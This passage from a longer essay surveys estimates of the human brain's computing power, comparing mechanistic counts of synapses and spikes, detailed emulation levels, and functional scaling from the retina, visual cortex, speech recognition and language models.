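Divided among roughly 20 billion cortical neurons, this comes to about 0.15 spikes per second each. Lennie's own estimate was 0.16 Hz, and it rose only to 0.94 Hz when he chose every uncertain value to minimize the estimated energy per spike. At 1.8 Hz the cortex would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13 Hz more than the whole body uses. Bostrom's 100 Hz would therefore take roughly seven times the body's energy supply.

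Carlsmith gave this argument the most weight and chose 0.1 to 1 Hz. Some of the neuroscientists he consulted preferred figures up to 10 Hz, which would mean Lennie was wrong by a factor of ten or more. If they are right, the upper end of every estimate based on counting spikes rises tenfold.

The brain's limited energy supply also makes some combinations of synapse count and firing rate unlikely. A neuron with more synapses uses more energy per spike, so a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron could probably sustain fewer spikes than one with 1,000. Reaching 1e15 requires multiplying the highest plausible synapse count by the highest plausible firing rate, and that combination may need more energy than the brain can get.

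### What one spike costs to reproduce

Each spike arriving at a synapse can be counted as a single operation, because a computer can reproduce its effect on the receiving neuron by adding the synapse's strength to a running total. Artificial networks also need a multiplication for each connection, but a spike either happens or doesn't, so the multiplication would only be by one or zero. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, since most estimates of the precision of real synapses and voltages are below 8 bits.

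In real synapses, many spikes fail to release any transmitter. A program could imitate this by drawing a random number from a simple distribution, which takes little computation. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, thought it was an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in a more complex way.

Modeling how the signal changes over time could require more operations. Channels in the receiving neuron's membrane open when transmitter arrives and then close, so the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Spikes add up when they arrive close together but may not when they arrive far apart, and a single addition per spike doesn't capture this difference. In a 2010 estimate, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations per spike for this rise and fall, plus one for the synapse's strength and at least 10 for learning.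 With 2.4e14 synapses and an average rate of 5 Hz, he arrived at 6e16 FLOP/s, which he described as a lower bound.

The estimate is a lower bound only if the firing rate of 5 Hz is right. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, Sarpeshkar's roughly 50 operations per spike give about 1e15 to 1e16 operations per second. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a model could summarise the time course of a synapse's response with little computation or leave it out. Carlsmith still used 100 operations per spike as his upper figure, to cover the time course and leave some room for other processes at the synapse. This raises the top of his range for synapses from 1e15 to 1e17 operations per second.

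### Updating every synapse each millisecond

All these figures assume that a synapse costs nothing while it waits for a spike. Many brain simulations work differently. They divide time into steps, often of one millisecond, and recalculate everything at every step. For 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that makes

1e14 to 1e15 × 1,000 = 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second

before anyone has decided how many operations an update takes. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, a synapse receives a spike in only one of every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so nearly all this work goes on synapses where nothing is arriving.

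In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) object to counting only spikes. They argue that a neuron also computes when it stays silent, because its inputs must determine that it should not fire. They compare counting spikes to estimating the size of a computer file by counting the 1s and ignoring the 0s. Since a neuron could fire about 100 times per second, they conclude that estimates based on one spike per second are too low by a factor of 100.

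The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because a file in which only one digit in a thousand is a 1 can be compressed to little more than 1% of its length. The positions of the 1s are enough to rebuild it. Simulations can use a similar shortcut. IBM's 2009 cortex simulator updated each neuron at every time step but did calculations for a synapse only when a spike arrived. Even a signal that fades between spikes needs no updating until the next spike if the program can calculate from the elapsed time how far it has faded.

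The objection is stronger for neurons than for synapses. A neuron's voltage depends on thousands of inputs arriving at different moments, and a model has to check whether that voltage has crossed the threshold. Carlsmith estimates the computation for this separately.

### Working out when a neuron fires

The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so one might expect this part of the calculation to be negligible. But if a computer updates every neuron 1,000 times per second while each synapse needs attention at most once per second, the two costs become similar. The total then depends on how detailed a model of the neuron has to be:

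| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Total for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model, updated every 1 ms | 13,000 | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, updated every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 1.2e17 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich designed his model to reproduce the same variety of firing patterns, such as firing that slows as an input continues, with much less computation. Carlsmith takes the Izhikevich figure as a reasonable default and considers Hodgkin–Huxley more than the brain's tasks require, so his range for this part is also 1e13 to 1e17. A program could need fewer operations if it collected a neuron's inputs over many steps and then calculated all its spikes at once.

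One simple neuron model predicted 96% of the spikes of a more detailed model to within two milliseconds, but nobody knows how faithful the detailed model is. A similar simple model predicted about 60% of the spikes of a real pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, and 82% of those of another type. Real neurons don't respond identically to the same input twice, so no model could reach 100%. These experiments also injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites and makes the spikes easier to predict.

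The best evidence for simple models comes from circuits whose function is known. In crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce the rhythms that control its muscles, and models that ignore the shape of each neuron reproduce those rhythms well. Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models still fail to reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

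### What dendrites might add

The models in the table treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Real dendrites can produce small spikes of their own, so inputs on the same branch can have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that this should not add much computation. A dendrite is a branching tree, so each branch combines only its own inputs and passes one result towards the cell body. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and that adding an input takes one operation while applying a threshold or similar function takes 10:

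- A point neuron needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations.
- A neuron with 10 branches of 100 inputs needs 10 × (100 + 10) for the branches and 10 + 10 for the cell body, or 1,120 operations.

The branches add only 11% to the computation. Since there can't be more branches than inputs, the increase can't exceed a factor of about 11.

But this calculation counts operations for every input at every step. If the computer operates only when a spike arrives, as in the basic formula, a neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving spikes at 1 Hz, gets about one spike per millisecond and needs about one addition for it. Calculating the neuron's 10 branches every millisecond would add 110 operations per spike. Carlsmith accepts that dendrites could multiply the total by 100 or 1,000 in this way, unless a program can avoid recalculating the branches at every step.

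### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from a study that David Beniaguev and colleagues released in 2020. They fed random spikes through 1,278 synaptic inputs into a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, which included the electrical behaviour of its dendrites. They then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated neuron's output millisecond by millisecond.

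The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each and explained about 95% of the variation in the simulated cell's voltage. Smaller networks failed. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single layer of 128 units was enough, so the difficulty came from these receptors rather than from the detail of the simulation in general. NMDA receptors let in more current when the membrane around them is already active, and their effects last a long time, so inputs interact more.

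Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs to run. Each layer looks at 35 time steps of its input, so every millisecond requires

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-and-add pairs for the first layer

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million for the other six

Rounding up to 10 million pairs, with two operations per pair 1,000 times per second, would give 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons.

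Even if the figure for a single layer 5 cell is right, the total for the brain is too high. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, and imitating a cell with about five synapses wouldn't take a seven-layer network. Applying the figure only to the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives about 3e20 operations per second, which is probably still too high because many of those neurons are smaller than the layer 5 cell.

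The researchers called their figure for one neuron an upper bound, because a more thorough search might find a smaller network that works as well. They also required the network to match voltages and spike times precisely, and the brain may not depend on either kind of precision. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that the network predicted data from real neurons, but it was matching a simulation, so the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

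The computation needed to predict something can also be very different from the computation it performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't be used to do a supercomputer's work. Similarly, the study shows that a neuron's response to random inputs is complicated, but not whether the brain uses those complications.

Beniaguev's team proposed testing this by training a real layer 5 neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a great deal of useful computation. Paul Christiano, another adviser on Carlsmith's project, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

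### Learning, chemical signals and glial cells

The estimate so far is based on fixed synapse strengths. In a real brain, these strengths change as people learn new skills, so a complete estimate has to include the operations needed to change them.

The simplest models strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the recent activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps three to five operations per update. If the brain learned by something like gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, Carlsmith expects that learning would roughly double the computation needed to run the network. Under the accounting that OpenAI used for ResNet-152, learning would triple it. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several linked variables, some fast and some slow, so that new memories don't erase old ones. This might multiply the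 computation by anything from 2 to 30.

The slowest changes would add almost nothing to the total, even if simulating each new spine took an enormous number of operations, because adult mice lose and regrow only 3% to 5% of the spines on their dendrites over two weeks. By Lennie's figures, more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signaling, so if energy use is any guide to computation, learning shouldn't more than double the total. Energy use may be a poor guide, though, since a process that uses very little energy can still take many operations to simulate.

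Most of the experts who gave a figure were comfortable with 1 to 100 operations per spike for learning, the range Carlsmith had already allowed for synapses. One dissenter, Konrad Kording, suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores through which current flows, which far outnumber synapses. Carlsmith calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate, which seems right because nobody knows what rule the brain uses to learn.

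The other kinds of signaling matter to behavior, but most of them seem to need little computation to reproduce. Neuropeptides, which are larger molecules that neurons release into the surrounding tissue, spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells. It may take about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. A simulation could represent much of this with one slowly changing number for each region.

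Glial cells are harder to leave out of the estimate. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes track whether the animal's movements are having any effect, and make it give up when they aren't. A human astrocyte may also touch about two million synapses, far more than a neuron has. But the brain has roughly as many glial cells as neurons, so if modeling the average glial cell took as much computation as modeling the average neuron, including glia would only double the total. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia do less signaling.

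Direct electrical connections between neurons could turn out to require the most computation. They pass current continuously, so a simulation might have to update them every millisecond. If so, they would require as much computation as all the spikes even if they were only a thousandth as numerous as ordinary synapses. Carlsmith sets them aside mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor, which is a weaker reason than he has for setting aside the other mechanisms.

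His estimates add up to a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The parts overlap neatly because he began with one operation per spike and then checked how much a hundredfold allowance would cover. He admits that his choices of low and high values are not principled.

### More detailed simulations

Other researchers started from the biology and asked how much of it a computer would have to copy. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of emulating a human brain at different levels of detail:

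| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of populations of neurons | 1e15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 1e18 |
| Electrical currents within each neuron | 1e22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals within each neuron | 1e25 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

The choice of level changes the answer by 28 orders of magnitude, so it matters far more than any of the quantities in the synapse formula. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that participants in a workshop on brain emulation considered the levels at 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOPS the most plausible. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and they were discussing how to copy a brain, which may take much more detail than matching its abilities.

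These levels lead to forecasts that are decades apart. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that $1 million would buy enough computing power for the 1e18 level by 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or by 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. For the 1e25 level, the corresponding years were 2044 and 2087.

Several authors have estimated about 1e21 using different methods. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated 1.075e21 FLOP/s in 2015 by including computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform. The philosopher Paul Thagard got the same order of magnitude by treating every protein as a processor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied 1e15 to 1e16 by 100 to account for the moments when neurons stay silent and by 1,000 for the complexity of each neuron, which gave 1e20 to 1e21.

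This agreement does not confirm the estimates. Thagard's calculation has almost nothing in common with the others, and the factor of 1,000 in the most recent one rests largely on Beniaguev's study. All of the estimates also assume that a computer must reproduce the extra activity inside neurons, which is the point in dispute.

### Carlsmith's judgement and the burden of proof

Carlsmith judged that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and put the chance that more than 1e21 is necessary below 10%. This still allows nearly a 50% chance that 1e15 is too little, in which case the true requirement could be thousands or even a million times higher. He also warned that the experts he interviewed were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards low figures.

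The experts disagreed partly because some started with simple models that had worked in some cases and wanted evidence before adding anything, while others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. Stephen Larson, who works on the simulated worm described earlier, argued that, given what is currently known, one should plan for the most demanding case.

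Neither side can meet the other's standard with current methods. Experimenters can't record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain or deliver whatever pattern of inputs they like. In most parts of the brain, they don't know what task a circuit performs, so they can't check whether a simplified model would perform it.

Carlsmith distinguishes how neuroscientists should work from how someone should bet today. Scientists may be right to study every detail, since that is how they learn which details matter, whereas a forecaster has to name a figure now. Nobody can rule out 1e21, but that doesn't make it the best guess.

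There are evolutionary arguments both for complex neurons and for simple ones. Evolution tends to add complications and might exploit any chemical process that helps an animal survive. But the neurons of simple animals resemble human ones, and the earliest neurons probably did simple jobs, which would suggest that human intelligence comes from having many more simple parts.

Computer chips provide a more useful comparison, because engineers know exactly what they compute. NVIDIA's V100 chip can perform about 1e14 FLOP/s. It has about 2e10 transistors and its clock ticks about 1e9 times per second, so counting one operation per transistor per tick would give 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. An estimate built from neurons and synapses could be too high for the same reason. There is some evidence that it is, since the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only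 about 10 underlying patterns.

The chip comparison shows that counting parts can mislead, but it doesn't show how large the error is for the brain, or even that the count must be too high. If synapses do more than current models include, a count of spikes will be too low. Better recordings might not settle the question. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods failed to reveal how it processes information.

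## Estimating the whole brain from one part: the retina, hearing and trained networks

A functional estimate takes the speed a computer needs to run a program that does the job of one piece of neural tissue, and scales it up to the whole brain:

operations per second for the brain = operations per second for the program × (size of the brain / size of the tissue)

This method works only if the program does everything the tissue does and the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size. Forecasters have applied it to the retina, the visual cortex, hearing and language, with results from 1e12 to 1e20 operations per second.

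### Moravec's calculation from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its roughly 100 million neurons turn light into signals, compare neighbouring points of the image and send the results to the brain along the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Moravec based his estimate of the whole brain on the retina because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and because robot vision programs did similar work.

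Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, indicating a difference in brightness across the patch or a change over time. Moravec treated each signal as one detection of an edge or of motion, which took a robot vision program about 100 instructions. He assumed that the retina processes ten images per second:

1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

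He then took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 1e8 MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second

Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons, less than a tenth of what it takes to run the Izhikevich model. He agreed that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

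The rate of ten images per second is also questionable. People stop seeing separate pictures at roughly that rate, but Carlsmith notes that Moravec knew people can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes per second. At 50 images per second, the estimate would be five times as high.

Moravec checked his result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer. That is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 1/30 efficiency, in which case the two should have been nearly evenly matched.

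This is a weak check, because Moravec had no separate evidence for the 1/30. If he had put the brain at 1e10 MIPS, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would have made the numbers agree just as well, and it would not have been implausible for a game the brain didn't evolve to play. Efficiency can be much lower still, since Moravec put people's ability to do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 1e14 of his figure for the whole brain. Matching people at a skill that comes unnaturally to them therefore shows very little about the brain's total capacity.

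### How many retinas make a brain

Moravec's own measurements do not easily give a ratio of 100,000. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes its volume at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain's volume is 30,000 times that. He later compared weights instead, in a passage that appears in *Early retirement*, a Foresight Institute blog post about when human-level AI might arrive. In that comparison, the brain is 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's 0.02 grams of "processing circuitry".

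Carlsmith cites a much larger estimate of the retina's size from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who gives an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres. The volume is then 0.4 cubic centimetres, and the brain is less than 4,000 times as large. Neither Sarpeshkar's area nor Moravec's can be right. An eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its whole inner surface is only about 1,800 square millimetres, and the retina lines more than half of it. With an area of 900 to 1,800 square millimetres and Sarpeshkar's thickness, the brain is about 5,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. Leaving out the light-sensitive cells, as Moravec's later version seems to do, would raise the ratio, but probably not to 75,000.

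Counting cells gives a lower ratio. By Moravec's figures the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, a ratio of 1,000. Most of the retina's neurons are light-sensitive cells, though, and without them the ratio is closer to 10,000.

A ratio based on synapses is higher but very uncertain. Sarpeshkar gives the retina about 1 billion synapses, but Carlsmith could not tell where the number came from. The forum post *Parameter vs Synapse?* gives about 10 billion, also without a source. If the brain has 1e14 to 4e14 synapses, the ratio could be from 10,000 to 400,000.

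| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Result for the brain, with 1e9 for the retina |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 1,000 | 1e12 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4e12 |
| Volume, from the size of the eyeball | 5,000 to 10,000 | 5e12 to 1e13 |
| Neurons, without light-sensitive cells | 10,000 | 1e13 |
| Volume, from Moravec's dimensions | 30,000 | 3e13 |
| Weight, from Moravec's later version | 75,000 | 7.5e13 |
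| Synapses | 10,000 to 400,000 | 1e13 to 4e14 |

The choice of ratio alone changes the estimate by a factor of 400. Moravec defended using volume and weight, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. He said evolution can produce two small neurons or one large one for the same energy and material, so a neuron count means little. Anders Sandberg replied that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure for their volumes to be comparable, and preferred to count neurons.

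Another problem with scaling by volume, noted in the Foresight Institute post, is that much of the brain is wiring, unlike the retina. Energy use seems the best basis for scaling, because spikes and synapses consume energy wherever they are, so it should track activity more closely than size does. It also gives nearly the same ratio as the corrected volume. On either basis, Moravec's method gives roughly 4e12 to 1e13 instructions per second for the brain, a tenth or less of his published figure.

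The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had made a similar calculation nine years earlier in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He also allowed 100 operations for each detection but assumed 100 detections per second for each fibre instead of ten, which gave 1e10 operations per second for the retina. He then scaled up by the number of neurons. The textbook he used gave a range of 1e10 to 1e12 neurons for the whole brain, so he multiplied the retina's figure by 100 to 10,000 and got 1e12 to 1e14 operations per second.

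Merkle noted that this agreed well with Moravec's estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because Merkle's higher rate for the retina offset his lower ratio of brain to retina. With Moravec's ratio of 100,000, Merkle's rate for the retina would have given 1e15. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, Merkle's method gives about 9e12.

Any ratio is misleading if the rest of the brain works differently from the retina. Signals in the retina run almost entirely in one direction, whereas the cortex is full of loops and has denser connections. The retina also probably changes much less with experience. It has to be transparent and fit inside an eye, and Moravec thought that these pressures made it more efficient than average brain tissue, so that scaling up from it would overestimate the brain's computation. The Foresight Institute post agrees and cuts the estimate to between 1e13 and 1e14,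 partly on the grounds that the retina doesn't learn. But that seems to support a higher estimate, because an estimate based on tissue that doesn't learn leaves out any computation that learning requires. Several retina researchers whom Carlsmith interviewed were still fairly comfortable with scaling up. Markus Meister, for instance, didn't see the retina as particularly simple compared with other neural circuits.

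### Whether detecting edges is all the retina does

Moravec's program did only part of the retina's job. Carlsmith lists several other parts. The retina's response to a moving object runs ahead of the object's image, which makes up for the delay in turning light into signals. If a regular series of flashes stops, the retina responds to the missing flash. It also adjusts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, although the firing of its neurons can vary by only about two.

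Extra functions need not add much computation. Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture the adjustment to light, and he didn't expect it to change the total much. Predicting the retina's spikes is a more demanding test, because a program that got them right in all conditions would cover every function of the retina, including undiscovered ones.

Simple models predict the cells' responses fairly well. In a 2016 talk, Meister described one that takes a weighted sum of the light in a patch and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Its predictions had an 80% correlation with the real responses to a naturalistic film. Real cells' responses to repeated showings of the same film had a correlation of only 85% to 90% with one another, so the model had little room to improve.

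Trained neural networks generally predict responses to natural scenes better, but they take far more computation. Carlsmith calculated how much computation two of them need.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict the spikes of salamander ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 between repeated recordings. The network uses about 2e10 FLOP to predict one second of activity, nearly all of it in layers that every cell shares, so the computation per cell depends on the number of cells. It is around 2e9 FLOP/s per cell with the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, and 1e7 with 2,500 cells. Carlsmith used the lower figure, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s for a million cells.

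Batty and colleagues modeled primate retinas with a smaller network, which captured about 80% of the variation that any model could explain. The network uses about 1e5 FLOP per 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 1e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how much more computation additional cells would need, so he assumed a separate network for each cell and got 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole retina. This estimate is probably too high, because the cells in the experiment shared a network.

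These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina. Carlsmith multiplied them by 1,000 to 1 million and got 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain, mostly above his mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17.

*Parameter vs Synapse?* offers one explanation for the gap. Moravec based his figure on handwritten code, which can be much more efficient than a trained network when programmers understand the task well. The post argues that his figure is close to worthless as a forecast if future AI consists of trained networks. That is a fair objection to using the figure to predict when trained systems will arrive, but it shows only that one way of doing the retina's job might need more than 1e9 operations per second.

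Carlsmith treated the network results as weak evidence for a higher figure, because the researchers had chosen their networks to predict well and had not looked for the smallest adequate ones. He also found it surprising that the functions Moravec left out could raise the computation required by four or five orders of magnitude. An ordinary image classifier needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels per second, detecting edges as a step towards naming the objects in them. The salamander network needs twice as much to handle 50 by 50 pixels in black and white.

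Neither network does everything the retina does. The researchers trained them on a narrow range of scenes and left out adaptation to light. A complete model might also need to reproduce how neighbouring cells fire together.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, does most of the visual processing that follows the retina's. Neuroscientists understand its function less well than the retina's, but some of what it does resembles what networks that classify photographs do. Cells in its first area, V1, respond to edges at particular angles, and so do units in the early layers of these networks. In one study, a model based on such a network explained 51.6% of the explainable variation in the firing of V1 cells in monkeys.

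Carlsmith started from the network EfficientNet-B2, which uses 1e9 FLOP per picture. Its top five guesses include the right label for about 95% of pictures, roughly as well as a person does on the same test. People can recognise about ten images per second, which would take the network 1e10 FLOP/s. He then had to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this kind of classification, and how much bigger the network would have to be to classify images as well as people really do.

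| | Share of the whole brain | Increase to reach human level | Result for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The increases are there because the standard test overstates the networks' abilities. It has 1,000 categories, and people can probably tell apart more than 10,000. When researchers tested image-recognition networks on ObjectNet, a set of pictures designed to remove helpful clues such as familiar backgrounds, accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. A network that did better on such pictures needed about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith admits that he had no basis for the further factor of ten in the bottom row.

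The share of the brain is even harder to pin down. V1 does much more than process pictures: in mice, its activity also depends on how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. In the monkey study, the picture on the screen accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the cells, and for an average of 28% in those. Carlsmith multiplied these figures together as a rough guide:

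1/2 × 28% × 50% = 7%

That is higher than the 1% of V1 he used in the bottom row, but a model that explains some share of a cell's variation doesn't necessarily do the same share of the cell's work. Carlsmith wasn't sure that the question of how much of the work a model does has an answer. He compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear what even a very low estimate, such as "at least a millionth", would mean.

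The amount of computation also depends on the task. A network that finds and outlines every object in a picture uses about 3e11 FLOP per picture, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2, but its task is closer to what people do when they look at a scene.

Carlsmith gave all these estimates less weight than the mechanistic ones because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody knows in enough detail what the visual cortex does. Nor is it clear in either case how much computation a complete replacement would need. Getting a figure much above 1e17 requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does only a thousandth of the computation needed to replace 1% of V1. He found that assumption hard to accept and took this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

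### From hearing to the whole brain

Kurzweil made a functional estimate from hearing in 2005. Lloyd Watts and colleagues had written programs that reproduce the functions of parts of the human auditory system, including the work of telling where sounds come from. As Carlsmith summarises the calculation, this took 1e11 calculations per second, and Kurzweil assigned the job to 0.1% of the brain:

1e11 / 0.001 = 1e14 calculations per second

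This estimate is the same as Moravec's figure for the brain, and a hundredth of the 1e16 that Kurzweil gave for reproducing the functions of all its regions. If locating sounds took 1% of the brain instead of 0.1%, the estimate would fall to 1e13.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most developed argument of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He compared the share of a computer's capacity that a trained network uses with the share of the brain that performs the same task. His reference computer performs 1e15 FLOP/s, about what $150,000 bought in 2017.

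machine's capacity / brain's capacity = task's share of the brain / task's share of the machine

Drexler compares the ratio of a task's computation to the computer's total with the ratio of the task's neural activity to all the activity in the brain at that moment. Each ratio is between similar quantities, so Drexler never has to decide how many FLOP a spike equals.

Drexler's clearest example is Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that the Chinese company Baidu introduced in 2015. By his figures, it needs about 1e9 FLOP/s to keep up with one person talking, a millionth of the machine's capacity. He estimated that the parts of the cortex that process sounds and words make up more than 1% of the brain, and assumed that a tenth of that, or a thousandth of the brain, does the equivalent of Deep Speech 2's job.

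0.001 / 0.000001 = 1,000

The machine could transcribe a million speakers at once. If a thousandth of the brain can transcribe one speaker, a whole brain devoted to transcription could transcribe a thousand. By this measure, the machine has 1,000 times the brain's capacity, which puts the brain at only 1e12 FLOP/s.

Drexler applied the same reasoning to images and translation:

| Task | Cost at human speed | Assumed share of the brain | Machine ÷ brain | Implied capacity of the brain |
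|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 1e9 FLOP/s | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1e12 FLOP/s |
| Classifying ten images per second | 1e10 FLOP/s | 0.1% | 100 | 1e13 FLOP/s |
| Translating one sentence per second | 1e11 FLOP/s | 1% | 100 | 1e13 FLOP/s |

For images he assumed that the visual cortex is more than 10% of the brain and that classification takes 1% of it. For translation he counted only vocabulary, grammar and idiom, and left out any deeper understanding of the text. He also converted Moravec's retina estimate, which makes the machine about 10 times as powerful as the brain. He thought the machine was actually more than 100 times as powerful, because a typical piece of brain is less active than a retina in use.

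He concluded that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. AI Impacts found published estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, so his speech example is at the bottom of that range.

### Objections to Drexler's comparison

Drexler acknowledges that every share of the brain in his table is a guess. He gives a range only for the early stages of vision, where he finds it hard to argue for a share above 10% or below 0.1%, and asks readers to put in their own numbers for the rest. Different assumptions can change the result greatly. Drexler and Carlsmith both started from an image classifier that uses 1e10 FLOP/s, but Drexler's figure for the brain was 1e13 and Carlsmith's highest was 3e17. About a factor of 30 of that gap comes from the share of the brain, and a factor of 1,000 from the allowance for reaching human level.

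Drexler made no such allowance for speech. He writes that Deep Speech 2 can "approach or exceed human accuracy", so it matched people on some tests and fell short on others. If matching them on every test took 1,000 times as much computation, his estimate for the brain would rise from 1e12 to 1e15 FLOP/s, and the machine would no longer have an advantage.

Transcription is also a much narrower task than hearing. A listener can tell who is speaking, where the voice is coming from and whether the speaker is annoyed, and can follow one conversation among many. Drexler tried to account for this by counting only a tenth of the relevant cortex. But the brain may not have a separable part that only turns sounds into words, in which case the tenth doesn't correspond to anything measurable. Drexler himself says that no neural system performs quite the same task as a machine.

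Drexler also deliberately left learning out of the comparison. He excluded the formation of long-term memories from the brain's side and counted only the compute for running trained networks on the machine's side. This treats both sides consistently, but it means his figure is an estimate for a brain that no longer learns.

He answers doubts about the shares by arguing that, for the brain to have more capacity than the machine, all of them would have to be far too high. Transcribing speech would have to take less than a millionth of the brain, classifying images less than a hundred-thousandth, and translating less than a ten-thousandth. These limits are respectively 1,000, 100 and 100 times smaller than his guesses. An average millionth of the brain contains about 86,000 neurons, and a housefly has about 100,000 by Moravec's count. It seems unlikely that so little tissue could turn speech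 into text.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the shares are guesses, since no reasonable guess at the share for speech comes near a millionth. It is less convincing about the machines' abilities. Drexler treats the agreement between his cases as support, but they all rely on the assumption that a network with a good test score has done the job of a substantial piece of cortex. If that assumption is wrong for one case, it is probably wrong for all of them in the same direction.

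The table is also biased toward tasks that need less computation, because the method works only for tasks machines could already do when the forecaster was writing, and machines tend to manage the less demanding ones first. Drexler could not include writing an essay or holding a conversation in 2019, because no network did those well.

A rough version of that calculation is now possible. Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters. At two operations per parameter and about 3.3 tokens per second, which is ordinary speaking speed, the model needs at most

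2 × 4.7e12 × 3.3 ≈ 3e13 FLOP/s

The brain's main language areas take up at most 6% of the cortex, or about 5% of the brain. If the model did only the work of those areas, its 3e13 FLOP/s would imply about 6e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the model can also do other things, including mathematics and programming, so it should be compared with a larger share of the brain, which lowers the estimate. The estimate would also be lower if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and higher if it writes out long reasoning before it answers. Even if the model did the work of the entire brain, the estimate would be 3e13 FLOP/s, which is 30 times what Drexler got from speech recognition.

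## Energy limits and communication as measures of capacity

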